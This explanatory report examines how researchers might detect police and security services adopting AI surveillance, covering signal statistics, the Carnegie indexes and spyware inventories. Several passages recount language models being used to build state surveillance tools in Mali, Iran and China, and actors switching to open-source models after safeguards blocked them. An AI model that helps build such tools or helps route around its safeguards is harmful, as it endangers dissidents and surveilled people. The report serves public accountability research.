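# Early signs that AI is reaching police and internal security forces

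## What is being predicted, and what makes a signal useful

Police forces and domestic intelligence agencies in many countries use artificial intelligence to identify, follow and profile people. Their software matches faces against watch lists, counts crowds, reads number plates and, more recently, sorts messages and writes up case files. The public tends to learn about these systems late. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, a 2022 essay for the US National Endowment for Democracy, Feldstein observed that debate often starts only once a system is in place.

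Researchers who want earlier warning look for traces of an acquisition in progress, such as an exhibit at a police fair, a tender (a public notice inviting bids), an export licence, a vendor's press release, or a new server on the internet. To judge whether a trace is useful, they have to decide which event it should predict and then find out how often that event follows.

### The agencies and their tools

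State security services are the forces that act inside a country, mainly the police, interior ministries and domestic intelligence agencies. Armed forces count only where they do the same work, as some Iranian paramilitary bodies do. Four kinds of tool matter most to these services.

Facial recognition compares a face on camera with stored pictures. The Hong Kong police switched it on across their street-camera network, SmartView, on 16 November 2026, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026). An officer enters the face of a suspect or missing person, and the system raises an alert when a camera detects that person. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that, according to the police, officers review whatever the system flags and the force keeps personal data for at most six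 months.

Video analysis covers everything else that software can extract from footage. SmartView had some of these functions well before it could search for faces. In February 2026 the police described its AI functions to legislators and gave estimating crowd sizes and reading number plates as examples (Hong Kong Legislative Council, *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme*, 2026).

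Mali's state intelligence service has a platform, Lakana 360, that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. These details come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the US company whose Claude models a single consultant used to engineer the platform.

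Companies sell governments spyware that secretly takes data from phones and computers. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group, which can copy a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) gives Pegasus its own section, alongside country cases that include Egypt, Sudan, Mexico and Bahrain. Spyware need not involve AI, but it matters here as a precedent because the same kinds of agency buy it and hide the purchase. Some agencies also write their own. Anthropic found that a provincial unit in Qom, Iran, had used Claude to build a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. When an agency builds its own tool, there is no sale for outsiders to detect.

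### Four stages of adoption

"AI has reached the police" can describe four quite different situations.

The weakest signal is an offer, meaning that a vendor has shown or pitched a product and somebody in the force has watched a demonstration or kept a brochure. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on a surveillance product made by S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which Anthropic describes as an apparently Israeli-Singaporean vendor. The reporters had found the company's brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure is good evidence of a pitch, but it does not establish that anyone bought the product.

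Purchase means an agency has awarded a contract. This commits the state, though projects stall at this stage too. In the Philippines, pressure from civil society and members of parliament held up funding for "Safe Philippines", a surveillance project the government had contracted with the Chinese company Huawei. Feldstein also mentions a smart-city project in Kenya that had barely begun after thirteen years.

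The next stage is installation, when the equipment is in place or the software is connected. By the end of 2025 the Hong Kong police had put up about 5,000 cameras and linked some 6,000 more belonging to other bodies. Facial recognition was still almost a year away, so the cameras alone were not proof of it. The delay was apparently not technical, since the police chief, Joe Chow, said early in 2026 that the force already had the capacity, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*.

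Routine use is the stage that matters to the people under surveillance, and it is the hardest to see from outside. Anthropic found a rare clear case in China, where a local state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad and then wrote up the method as a manual. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* reports that police in Chengdu, a large Chinese city, connected the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their data centres in February 2025, but this shows only that the model was installed. Eight months later, Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, judged that most police applications of the model in China were still pilots and that officers mostly used it to draft documents and for other basic tasks. The drafting claim deserves some caution because its source is a 2024 book that predates the rush to adopt DeepSeek.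 Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describes more ambitious uses, including tracking suspects, linking related cases and checking case files for gaps in the evidence. The accounts are compatible if a few showcase units do the ambitious work while most officers write reports.

Broad surveys tend to leave out these differences. Feldstein's table of 67 "swing states" (weak democracies and hybrid regimes), for example, has a single yes-or-no column for AI surveillance capabilities.

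The stages can also repeat or be skipped. Hong Kong in effect went through them twice, once for the cameras and again for the software that searches their footage. Language models make it possible to skip stages. The Malian consultant needed only a subscription to Claude, and the finished platform runs on models installed on local machines, so it kept working when Anthropic banned the account. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company had seen other actors move to open-source models once its safeguards got in their way. An agency that downloads a free model doesn't issue a tender or receive a shipment.

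### Where each signal sits

The table matches each candidate signal with the stage it sits closest to. The placements are approximate, and single cases will break them.

| Signal | Closest stage | What it can establish on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit or delegation at a police fair | Offer | Vendor and agency had a chance to meet |
| Vendor partnership or police training deal | Offer, sometimes purchase | The two sides have a working relationship |
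| Budget request or procurement plan | Shortly before purchase | The agency wants the tool and is seeking money |
| Tender | Shortly before purchase | The agency is inviting bids |
| Award notice | Purchase | A named company has won the contract |
| Export licence | Around purchase | The seller's government has allowed the sale |
| Customs record | Installation | Goods have crossed the border |
| Server found by an internet scan | Installation | Somebody is running the product |
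| Leaked files | Any stage, usually after the fact | Depends on the file |
| AI company's misuse report | Routine use, occasionally a pilot | Somebody has used the model for surveillance |
| Sanctions listing | Routine use | A government objects to something already done |

A leading indicator becomes public before the event it should reveal, a coincident indicator at about the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards. Which label applies depends on the event. An award notice coincides with the purchase, but it comes before installation and use and after the sales pitch. Anthropic's report came too late for Mali, where the intelligence service had already deployed its platform. It came early for the vendor S2T, whose product was still a pilot when Anthropic banned an account apparently working for it in June 2026.

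Lead time is the interval between a signal becoming public and the event. It starts at publication, because a contract signed in March that leaks in December gives no warning before December.

Hong Kong shows how much lead times can vary within one case. The Standard's *Police to set up 2000 security cameras across the city* reported in early 2024 that Raymond Siu, then police commissioner, had announced 2,000 cameras and would not rule out facial recognition. That was more than two and a half years before facial recognition was switched on, but the statement was too vague to support much of a forecast. In July 2025, *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), from the public broadcaster RTHK, reported that the force was aiming for the end of that year. This signal was far more specific and came almost sixteen months ahead, but its date was more than ten months too early.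 Chow's hope in February 2026 for "this year or the next", reported in RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026), proved right nine months later, but observers in 2025 could not have known which official's timetable to believe.

### Four measures and an invented example

Timing is one half of a signal's quality. Reliability is the other, and it takes four measures to describe.

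The base rate is the share of all the countries watched that adopt in a given period, whether or not they show the signal. Precision is the share of countries showing the signal that go on to adopt. Recall is the share of adopting countries that showed the signal beforehand. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears among adopters divided by how often it appears among the other countries. A ratio of 1 means that the signal does not help predict adoption, because it appears equally often in both groups.

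In this invented example, a researcher watches 60 countries for two years, and police in 12 of them begin to use facial recognition. The base rate is therefore 20%. For each country, the researcher has recorded two signals: whether its police sent a delegation to a surveillance trade fair, and whether an agency published a tender for a facial recognition system.

| | Fair delegation | Tender |
|---|---|---|
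| Seen among the 12 adopters | 9 | 6 |
| Seen among the 48 others | 24 | 2 |
| Precision | 9 of 33 = 27% | 6 of 8 = 75% |
| Recall | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 12 = 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 75% ÷ 50% = 1.5 | 50% ÷ 4.2% = 12 |
| Adoption where the signal is absent | 3 of 27 = 11% | 6 of 52 = 12% |

A delegation raises the chance of adoption from 20% to 27%, which is too small a rise to justify a headline, but it helps narrow the search. A researcher who follows only the 33 countries that sent delegations drops almost half the list and misses three adopters. A tender raises the chance to 75%, enough to justify a public warning or a letter to the vendor's government, but a researcher who waits for tenders misses half the adopters.

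The bottom row shows that a country's absence from the fair is hardly more reassuring than the absence of the other signal, even though the fair has the higher recall. Half of the non-adopters also attended, so staying away is only weak evidence that a country won't adopt.

Unlike precision, the likelihood ratio can be applied to a set of countries with a different base rate. With 12 adopters and 48 others, the odds of adoption before any signal are 1 to 4. Multiplying by the tender's ratio of 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is the 75% in the table. If only 5% of countries adopt, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the same tender with the same ratio gives 12 to 19, or about 39%. The forecast is much weaker even though the signal is equally good. Any claim that a signal "was right three times out of four" therefore needs to include the base rate.

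The tender's ratio depends on only two false alarms, and a third would cut it from 12 to 8. Real studies of rare purchases have similarly small counts. The table also leaves out timing. A delegation may attend a fair two years before anyone signs a contract, while a tender may come a few months before the award. Attendance can therefore be useful as an early signal, particularly if it prompts a researcher to start looking for tenders, which combines the two signals.

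### Why authoritarian states are the harder case

Secrecy about surveillance is common in democracies too. Feldstein cites Eduardo Ferreyra, of an Argentine civil liberties group, who describes governments that avoid publishing contracts for surveillance technology and delay or ignore requests for information. Privacy International found in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study centred on Britain, that intelligence agencies use AI "almost entirely in secret". But democracies also have parliaments, courts and newspapers that can make some of the record public, as legislators did in the Philippines. Where these are weak or absent, outside observers depend on what the state chooses to release.

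A state can release a lot of information and still leave out the most useful part. The Hong Kong police gave legislators a paper with a detailed budget of about HK$4.07 billion for the next phases of SmartView and a date for the contract. They also proposed "direct engagement", or going straight to a chosen supplier, citing national security and geopolitical risk. The paper names no supplier and does not contain the words "facial recognition". It refers to "early identification" of wanted persons, so a researcher searching official documents for "facial recognition" would have missed it nine months before the switch-on.

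Concealment of this kind mainly lowers recall. Suppose that in the invented countries, half the agencies that would have published a tender buy directly instead. Tenders now appear in 3 of the 12 adopters and 1 of the 48 others. Precision is still 75% and the ratio is still 12, so a tender is as strong a sign of adoption as before, but recall has dropped to 25%. Among countries with no tender, 16% adopt, close to the 20% rate across all the countries, so the absence of a tender in a closed state is very weak evidence that it is not adopting.

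Publicity does the opposite damage by creating false signals. A government may announce a system to look modern or to frighten people, and the system doesn't have to work to do either. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese surveillance equipment largely "security theater", meant to intimidate. The Hong Kong police list a "strong deterrent effect" among the expected benefits of more cameras, and deterrence works only if people know about the cameras. Suppose six more non-adopters publish a tender for show and never follow it through. Tenders would then appear in 6 adopters and 8 non-adopters, so precision would fall from 75% to 43% and the likelihood ratio from 12 to 3.

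Whether a government is more likely to exaggerate or hide a tool probably depends on what the tool does. Cameras deter people who believe they work, so a government has a motive to exaggerate what they can do. Spyware is useful only while the target suspects nothing, so a government has a motive to hide it. Language models that read intercepted messages seem more like spyware, though Chinese police stations have advertised harmless uses of language models. One in Nanchang publicised using DeepSeek to look up the law in a family's housing dispute.

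Closed states also make it hard to measure how well a signal predicts adoption. Every figure in the invented table depends on the researcher knowing which countries adopted, but an apparent false alarm may be a country that adopted in secret. If 6 of the 24 "others" that sent delegations to the fair had been secretly using facial recognition, the fair's precision would be 45% instead of 27%, and the researcher would have no way of telling.

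## What the records of facial recognition and spyware show

Testing a signal requires a record of which countries adopted the tools and when. The two best-known attempts, one covering surveillance AI and the other commercial spyware, come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Both help show where the tools have gone, but they are much weaker on when the tools arrived and what the police did with them.

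### Carnegie's index of surveillance AI

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) examined 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75 of them (43%). The countries came from a list kept by Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates political systems. The list omits microstates. A country counted if it had safe cities (found in 56 countries), facial recognition (64) or "smart policing" (52), meaning software that directs patrols, predicts crime or helps investigators.

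One full-time researcher, with help from volunteers, went country by country through news articles, company documents, academic papers, reports by campaign groups and submissions from experts. Blogs and similar pages counted only if other sources backed them up. Most of the material dated from 2017 to 2019. A country got a yes in the index if any system was documented there. Feldstein chose not to score how heavily governments used these systems, because information was so scarce that the scores would have reflected the researcher's own bias.

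The index found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies, 41% of weaker democracies, 41% of autocracies that hold elections and 37% of closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for their leaders. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. The index relies on newspapers and company documents, which contain more evidence of surveillance in countries with a free press and public contracts, so the 37% is better read as a minimum. Money may also matter, since the index found AI surveillance in 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets.

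Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. NEC of Japan supplied 14, the most of any non-Chinese company. US companies were present in 32 countries, led by IBM with 11. Chinese sellers often offered soft loans, notably in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan. Tracking only Chinese vendors would still have missed 12 of the 75 adopters. Buyers also mix suppliers. In Saudi Arabia, as Feldstein later described, Huawei had contracts for safe cities, NEC provided facial recognition cameras, and the British arms maker BAE supplied systems for intercepting internet traffic.

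*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the count to 97 of 179 countries (54%), 52 of them democracies. Facial recognition in public places had reached 78 countries, smart policing 69 and safe cities 64. The update also counted social media monitoring, in 38 countries, but left out airport border gates and systems in private places such as malls.

The difference between the two totals may overstate adoption. If all 22 additional countries had acquired a system in the two and a half years between the counts, that would be about a fifth of those without a documented one in 2019. But the March 2022 update had an extra category and a slightly longer list of countries, and a newly published article about an old system would also have added a country to the total. A comparison in the 2019 paper suggests how large such effects can be. The survey *Freedom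 on the Net 2018*, whose research period ended in May 2018, had found Chinese surveillance AI in 18 of 65 countries, and a year later the Carnegie index found it in 47 of the same 65. The paper presents this as a rise, but 29 countries is a lot for a single year, and much of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

### The critique by IPVM

The sharpest published criticism is *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance. Its writers know the equipment, and they found both overstatements and understatements in Carnegie's paper.

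They thought the index missed a great deal. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. A US shop sold online the same facial recognition camera that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state's surveillance of Uyghurs is most intense. Feldstein replied that the index was about government use at scale, and that a thousand facial recognition cameras connected to a command centre in a capital city were very different from a few bought by a police department. The distinction is reasonable, but the published index does not make it, because it records the same "yes" in both cases.

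The index also included systems without AI. It cited case studies by the camera maker Axis from China and South Korea in 2009 and from Argentina in 2013, all describing ordinary network cameras. Feldstein accepted this and corrected the index. On Canada, IPVM found one source about a city's water leak sensors and another about shopping malls testing facial recognition. Feldstein answered that the source about leak sensors was in the project's library but had never counted towards Canada's entry, and he relabelled it to make that clear. He removed the mall article because a private company ran the malls.

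The list of "key companies" in each country was the least accurate part. China's entry included Axis, which had a negligible presence there, and omitted Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition firm that did 95% of its business in China. SenseTime, another Chinese firm and at the time the world's most valuable AI start-up, appeared only under Mongolia. The US entry included Pelco, based on a press release and a dubious market report, but omitted BriefCam, which IPVM called by far the most common AI service among US police departments. IPVM concluded that the ranking of suppliers mostly showed which companies had documented their projects best, which put Huawei and IBM at the top. The 2019 paper had warned that Huawei might have an incentive to publicise its capabilities while other companies kept documents hidden.

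Feldstein told IPVM that he wanted to keep the company names but also to be accurate about who supplied what. The 2022 version describes the column as "frequently mentioned companies", which is closer to what it measures. The update still records only whether a country has a documented system, so it doesn't address IPVM's complaint that the index made China and Western democracies look comparable when China's use was far higher. It is also unclear how many other entries rested on conventional cameras, because IPVM checked sources for only a handful of countries, too few to estimate an error rate for the rest.

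### Carnegie's inventory of spyware

Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that at least 74 governments contracted with commercial firms for spyware or digital forensics between 2011 and 2023. Digital forensics here means tools that copy the contents of phones police have seized. The inventory excludes network monitoring and hacking by states' own staff.

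More autocracies than democracies have bought spyware, 44 against 30. The world had roughly as many democracies as autocracies in those years, so the two numbers can be compared. The reversal from the AI index may reflect a real difference in demand, but it may also reflect how the evidence comes to light. Safe cities tend to become known through the vendor's publicity or a city hall announcement, and spyware through a leak or an infected phone, often one belonging to a journalist or an opposition politician. Researchers also look for spyware where they already suspect repression.

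The suppliers are also concentrated in a few countries. Firms based in Israel or connected to it had sold to 56 of the 74 governments. Italy and Germany came next, far behind, mainly because of Hacking Team and FinFisher, two companies already past their peak. Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries in 2015, when a breach exposed 400 gigabytes of its files, including customer invoices. Feldstein and Kot acknowledge that the breach gave journalists far more information about Hacking Team than they had about its competitors, and that the press may have overlooked other vendors.

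The source list published with *Mapping the Shadowy World of Spyware and Digital Forensics Sales* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) consists mainly of major newspapers and of advocacy and research groups such as Freedom House, Privacy International and Citizen Lab, a Toronto laboratory that scans the internet for spyware servers. The inventory is unlikely to include a government that none of these sources has investigated.

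The inventory has one advantage over the AI index, because it lists events separately instead of merging everything known about a country into a single row. An event still shows only that an agency had the product by then. It is also hard to say what counts as a first purchase of spyware, because customers change suppliers. As FinFisher and Hacking Team declined, governments moved to NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru. Egyptian operators used NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator at the same time against the opposition politician Ayman Nour. A new contract may therefore be a replacement. Such a contract matters to a human rights group, but it is a poor test of a signal meant to predict adoption.

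Some spyware buyers disappear from the record because they switch to free tools. Feldstein and Kot describe APT36, a hacking group based in Pakistan that targeted officials and activists with a tool it had downloaded for free from the code-sharing site GitHub and slightly modified. Some spyware users were therefore already missing from the record before anyone could download a language model in the same way.

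An earlier edition, from December 2020, counted 65 governments. Like the increase in the AI index, the increase to 74 is not an adoption rate, because the newer edition added digital forensics and drew on two more years of heavy press coverage.

### Newer counts

The most recent figure for spyware comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In April 2026 it said that around 100 countries had bought commercial hacking software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The NCSC based the earlier figure on classified intelligence and on academic, industry and public material, and counted more than 80 buyers over the previous decade, as The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns* reported.

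The NCSC published its 2023 assessment about a month after Carnegie's inventory came out, so the two can be compared. The NCSC has access to secret information, yet it found only a few more buyers than two researchers working from public sources. This is encouraging for open research but not conclusive, because some of Carnegie's 74 governments may have bought only phone-extraction tools. The NCSC also gave a total without naming the buyers, so outsiders can't check how far the two sets overlap.

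Many later figures repeat older ones. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, stated in a 2024 report that at least 80 countries have procured spyware, but the report's footnote leads back to The Record's April 2023 article. There seems to be no equally recent count for facial recognition. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*, which summarises a 2024 article from the news site Rest of World, puts the number of countries whose agencies use it at 78. Carnegie's 2022 update gives the same number, based on data that end in March of that year. Privacy International's own global report of October 2026 collects cases and does not attempt a census.

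| Record | Data up to | Countries | What puts a country on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI index, Feldstein | 2019 | 75 of 176 | A documented safe city, facial recognition or smart policing system |
| AI index, updated, Feldstein | March 2022 | 97 of 179 | The same, or social media monitoring |
| Spyware inventory, Feldstein and Kot | Early 2023 | 74 | A documented deal for spyware or phone extraction |
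| NCSC, as reported by The Record | April 2023 | More than 80 | A purchase of commercial spyware, partly from secret sources |
| NCSC, as reported by SOFX | April 2026 | About 100 | A purchase of commercial hacking software |

### What the records lack

The most serious gap is the lack of dates. In the 2019 paper, Feldstein called it "nearly impossible" to establish in which year a given system was in use. Some of the sources go back to 2012, so a yes in the 2019 index could describe a system that was seven years old or one just switched on. Without an adoption date, the lead time of any earlier signal is also unknown. For example, a trade fair in 2016 may have come before or after a purchase.

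The records also have no confirmed non-adopters. A country missing from the index is one for which the researchers found too little evidence. They named eight for which they had some evidence, but not enough: Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. Adding them would raise the 2019 share from 43% to 47%. Several are closed or repressive states, which are among the countries a forecaster most wants to classify.

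The description of the 2022 dataset says both that governments in the 97 countries "have acquired" these capabilities and that the countries are "actively using" them. The evidence often supports only acquisition, so the records are best treated as lists of probable purchases. Feldstein wrote in 2019 that it was hard to determine whether AI use was "more speculative than real".

Using such a record to test early signals creates a less obvious problem. The index relies partly on company announcements and press reports of deals. In a test of whether vendor announcements predict adoption, the same press release may count as both the signal and the evidence of adoption, which would make the announcements look more predictive than they are. Spyware records have a similar problem, because Citizen Lab's scans are both a possible early signal and a source for the inventory. A fair test needs separate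 proof of adoption, such as a court case, an audit or an officer's testimony. The problem also affects research that builds on the index, including a dataset of trade deals that economists assembled from it.

Despite these faults, the totals allow a crude estimate of the base rate. The AI index rose from 75 countries to 97 in two and a half years, or about 18% of the remaining countries every two years. The NCSC's figures for spyware rose from 80 to 100 in three years, out of some 195 countries, which gives about 12% of the remaining countries every two years. Both estimates are rough, because late discoveries push them up and secret purchases push them down. They suggest that the 20% in the invented example was about the right size, and that a forecaster who predicted "no" for every remaining country over two years would usually be right.

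### Do installed systems work?

Buying surveillance equipment matters less if the equipment has little effect. Feldstein cites Lahore, where the Pakistani authorities installed 8,000 cameras in 2016 as part of a safe city project. Crime in the surrounding province of Punjab then rose or stayed flat for several years. The comparison is loose because the crime figures cover the whole province and there is no similar city without cameras to compare with Lahore. Crime figures also measure what the vendor promised, and a security service may have wanted something else. Feldstein quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who judged the evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China to be "thin to nonexistent".

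*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes a more general argument for doubt. Software that predicts who is dangerous produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the police act. If the threshold is low, the state catches more of its real opponents but also harasses many harmless people, who may turn against it. Raising the threshold spares more harmless people but misses more real opponents. The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that better engineering cannot remove it, especially since real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour and local officials manipulate the figures.

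Invented numbers show why rarity matters so much. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers whom the government wants to find.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers flagged | 90% | 40% |
| Share of everyone else flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers caught | 900 | 400 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 600 |
| Other people flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
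| Chance that a flagged person is an organiser | 0.9% | 29% |

At the low threshold, the software wrongly flags only one innocent person in a hundred, but the police still have to deal with more than a hundred innocent people for every organiser.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say China has swung between the two settings, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, with people holding up blank sheets of paper to signal dissent without using forbidden words, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation. The episode shows a state retreating after restricting too many people, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The crowds were protesting against lockdowns, the economy was also under strain, and a manual system of permits and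 neighbourhood guards might have provoked the same anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite the registry in which large Chinese platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms since March 2022, but it concerns what people see online more than whom the police arrest.

Even a perfect prediction needs someone to act on it, and Lian points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that the people who carry out repression can shirk, defect or disobey. Writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues similarly question the assumption that AI inherently favours autocracies in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026).

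Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) reports that police in Chinese cities increasingly work in command centres, watching screens of data that AI has gathered and filtered. Weber writes that language models are now taking over from the officers who used these data to direct units on the street. He thinks AI is increasingly able to handle the whole cycle of police work, from collecting information to planning and patrolling, and he expects the robots that now support officers to start detaining dissidents themselves. If that happened, robots would replace some of the officers who might disobey orders.

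It is uncertain how far this has gone, since Cheung and Lau gave a more modest account of police use of DeepSeek in the same month as Weber's essay. The accounts may differ because Weber is concerned with the direction of the whole system, while Cheung and Lau were looking at a single model. Weber also doesn't think the system is airtight, and he calls human unpredictability the Communist Party's "Achilles' heel", particularly when officials blunder and cause hardship.

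The evidence that surveillance technology works comes mostly from individual cases. The best attested is from Russia. On 4 July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the authorities had violated a lone protester's rights by convicting him, with the help of facial recognition, of failing to give notice of his demonstration (Zalnieriute, 2023). The court examined how the technology was used, not just its purchase. Moscow police also use it to arrest people who might be on their way to a protest, according to Privacy International, and officers have gone to other protesters' homes afterwards. In India, police used facial recognition to arrest people before they reached a rally, according to a Tech Policy Press account cited in *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter on digital surveillance.

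Privacy International gathered many more such cases for its October 2026 report. In a summary (*New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*) published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, Privacy International says that governments use facial recognition at protests both openly and secretly, and that some have banned face coverings to make it easier. The report's country studies of facial recognition cover Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the United Kingdom. The spyware chapter is broader and includes Poland, Greece, El Salvador, the Gulf monarchies and the US immigration service.

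There is little doubt that spyware does what its sellers promise. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, investigators found Pegasus on the phones of people close to him, and Feldstein and Kot think the killers probably used the data it collected.

Cases like these show that a tool can work, but not how often it does. Privacy International set out to document abuse, so it would not have included a force whose cameras never matched anybody. The cases also weaken the calibration argument less than they seem to. In the Russian case the police had an image of a protester and needed to identify the person. A phone infected with Pegasus belongs to somebody the agency has already chosen. In neither case does software have to pick an unknown future opponent out of millions, the task in which errors accumulate. The arrests on the way to protests lie somewhere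 in between. They may rest on a watch list of people who have protested before, in which case the police are again recognising faces they know, and the mistakes fall on harmless people on the list.

Language models could reduce the work those mistakes create for police. Weber argues in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* that generative AI makes repression cheaper. In the invented city, the hundred thousand people wrongly flagged are a burden partly because officers have to look into each of them. A model that reads people's messages and files could clear most of the people flagged with little police work, and the government could then keep the low threshold. The model would make its own errors, and it would have little information about citizens who had moved their conversations offline.

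## Statistical studies of who buys, and when

Carnegie's index has no adoption dates, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a warning sign came before adoption. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, has since given the year of more than a thousand deals from 2008 to 2021 in which a company supplied surveillance AI to a customer in another country. The April 2025 version is the fullest statistical account of which countries buy, from whom and in what circumstances.

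### How the economists collected the deals

The study began with the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of Carnegie's 2019 paper. Software extracted the text and picked out the seller's country, the buyer's country, the company, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an international deal.

Next they searched the website and press coverage of every company Carnegie had named, which produced 15,351 sources. To check how many deals the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found two mistakes. Google may be an easy test, since its deals get plenty of coverage in English, while the researchers had to machine-translate foreign-language sources. They also went through the 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database, in case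 Carnegie's concern with repression had skewed its choice of companies.

The final list has 1,636 deals, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese firms made 250 of the deals and American firms 215. Most of the analysis covers only the 100 largest economies. Within that group, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

Many of the customers are not police forces. The economists included sales from one company to another, because local firms often resell to the state. One entry is the security equipment that Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The data therefore track surveillance AI entering a country, whether or not the police buy it. The results were similar when the economists repeated their main tests on smart city deals alone, where they treat the government as the buyer.

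### Comparing AI with other technology

Large economies and neighbouring countries trade more of everything, so a raw count of deals would mostly reflect size and distance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods. For each pair of countries, they noted whether one had sold the other any surveillance AI, and whether it had sold goods in each of 16 UN trade categories linked to robots, drones, genomics and similar fields. AI has no trade category, so the AI data come from the collected deals. Controlling for GDP and distance, the researchers then estimated the difference between two groups of buyers in their chance of buying AI, minus any difference for the other goods.

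In an invented example, China sells robots to 95% of mature democracies and 95% of other countries, and surveillance AI to 60% of mature democracies and 82% of other countries. The gap is zero for robots and 22 percentage points for AI, so China's AI exports lean towards countries that are not mature democracies by 22 points.

The actual estimate is also 22 points. Mature democracies are countries that score at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. All other countries, from flawed democracies to closed dictatorships, form a single group. The estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, and the true figure usually lies within two standard errors, so it could be anywhere from about 2 to 42. For American exports the estimate is −1.5 points with a standard error of 7.7, which shows no clear lean.

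A country's politics predicts who supplies its surveillance AI better than it predicts whether the country buys any. Across all exporters, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.3 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced goods would suggest. But they were also 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import those other goods. These differences almost cancel out, so a given exporter was about as likely to have sold surveillance AI to an autocracy as to a mature democracy of the same economic size at the same distance.

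Without the adjustment for size, mature democracies average 18.2 recorded deals, against 8.5 for the other countries. For Chinese deals alone, the averages are 1.6 and 2.2. Whether a country is autocratic is therefore a poor guide to whether it will buy, though Chinese vendors are a better place to start looking if it is. Feldstein reached a similar view in 2019, calling regime type a poor predictor of adoption, but he measured it differently, using an average of three democracy ratings listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*.

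### Aid, wealth and home-grown AI

The economists found no evidence that Chinese aid is an early sign of a country buying Chinese surveillance AI, though a country that already runs on Chinese-built infrastructure might find Chinese cameras easier to add. A country that received one standard deviation more Chinese aid, a large difference given how much countries vary, was 0.4 points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, with a standard error of 4.9. Adding aid to the regression left the lean towards autocracies almost unchanged.

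Direct financing is a possible exception. The increase was 3.6 points when only direct financing was counted, with a standard error of 2.1. This falls short of the usual threshold for a reliable result, about twice the standard error. But Feldstein found Chinese sellers offering soft loans in several countries, so loans probably deserve more attention than aid as a whole.

The lack of a domestic AI industry does predict purchases. Among autocracies and weak democracies, the less a country had invested in AI, the more its purchases leaned towards China. An earlier abstract of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* featured this finding as prominently as the one on political unrest, but by April 2025 it had moved to a footnote and an appendix. The estimate is precise, but its size is hard to interpret because the economists rescaled both variables. Low AI investment may also be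 partly a sign of poverty, which the regression does not fully account for because it controls for total GDP but not income per head.

They also compared regime type with 167 other economic, social and political characteristics, splitting countries at the median each time. Only three were associated with a larger increase in Chinese sales than the 22 points for autocracy and weak democracy: high energy production (29 points), a large labour force (24) and a large number of votes cast (23). Countries with above-median national income per head were 24 points less likely to buy, so low income predicts Chinese sales about as well as politics does.

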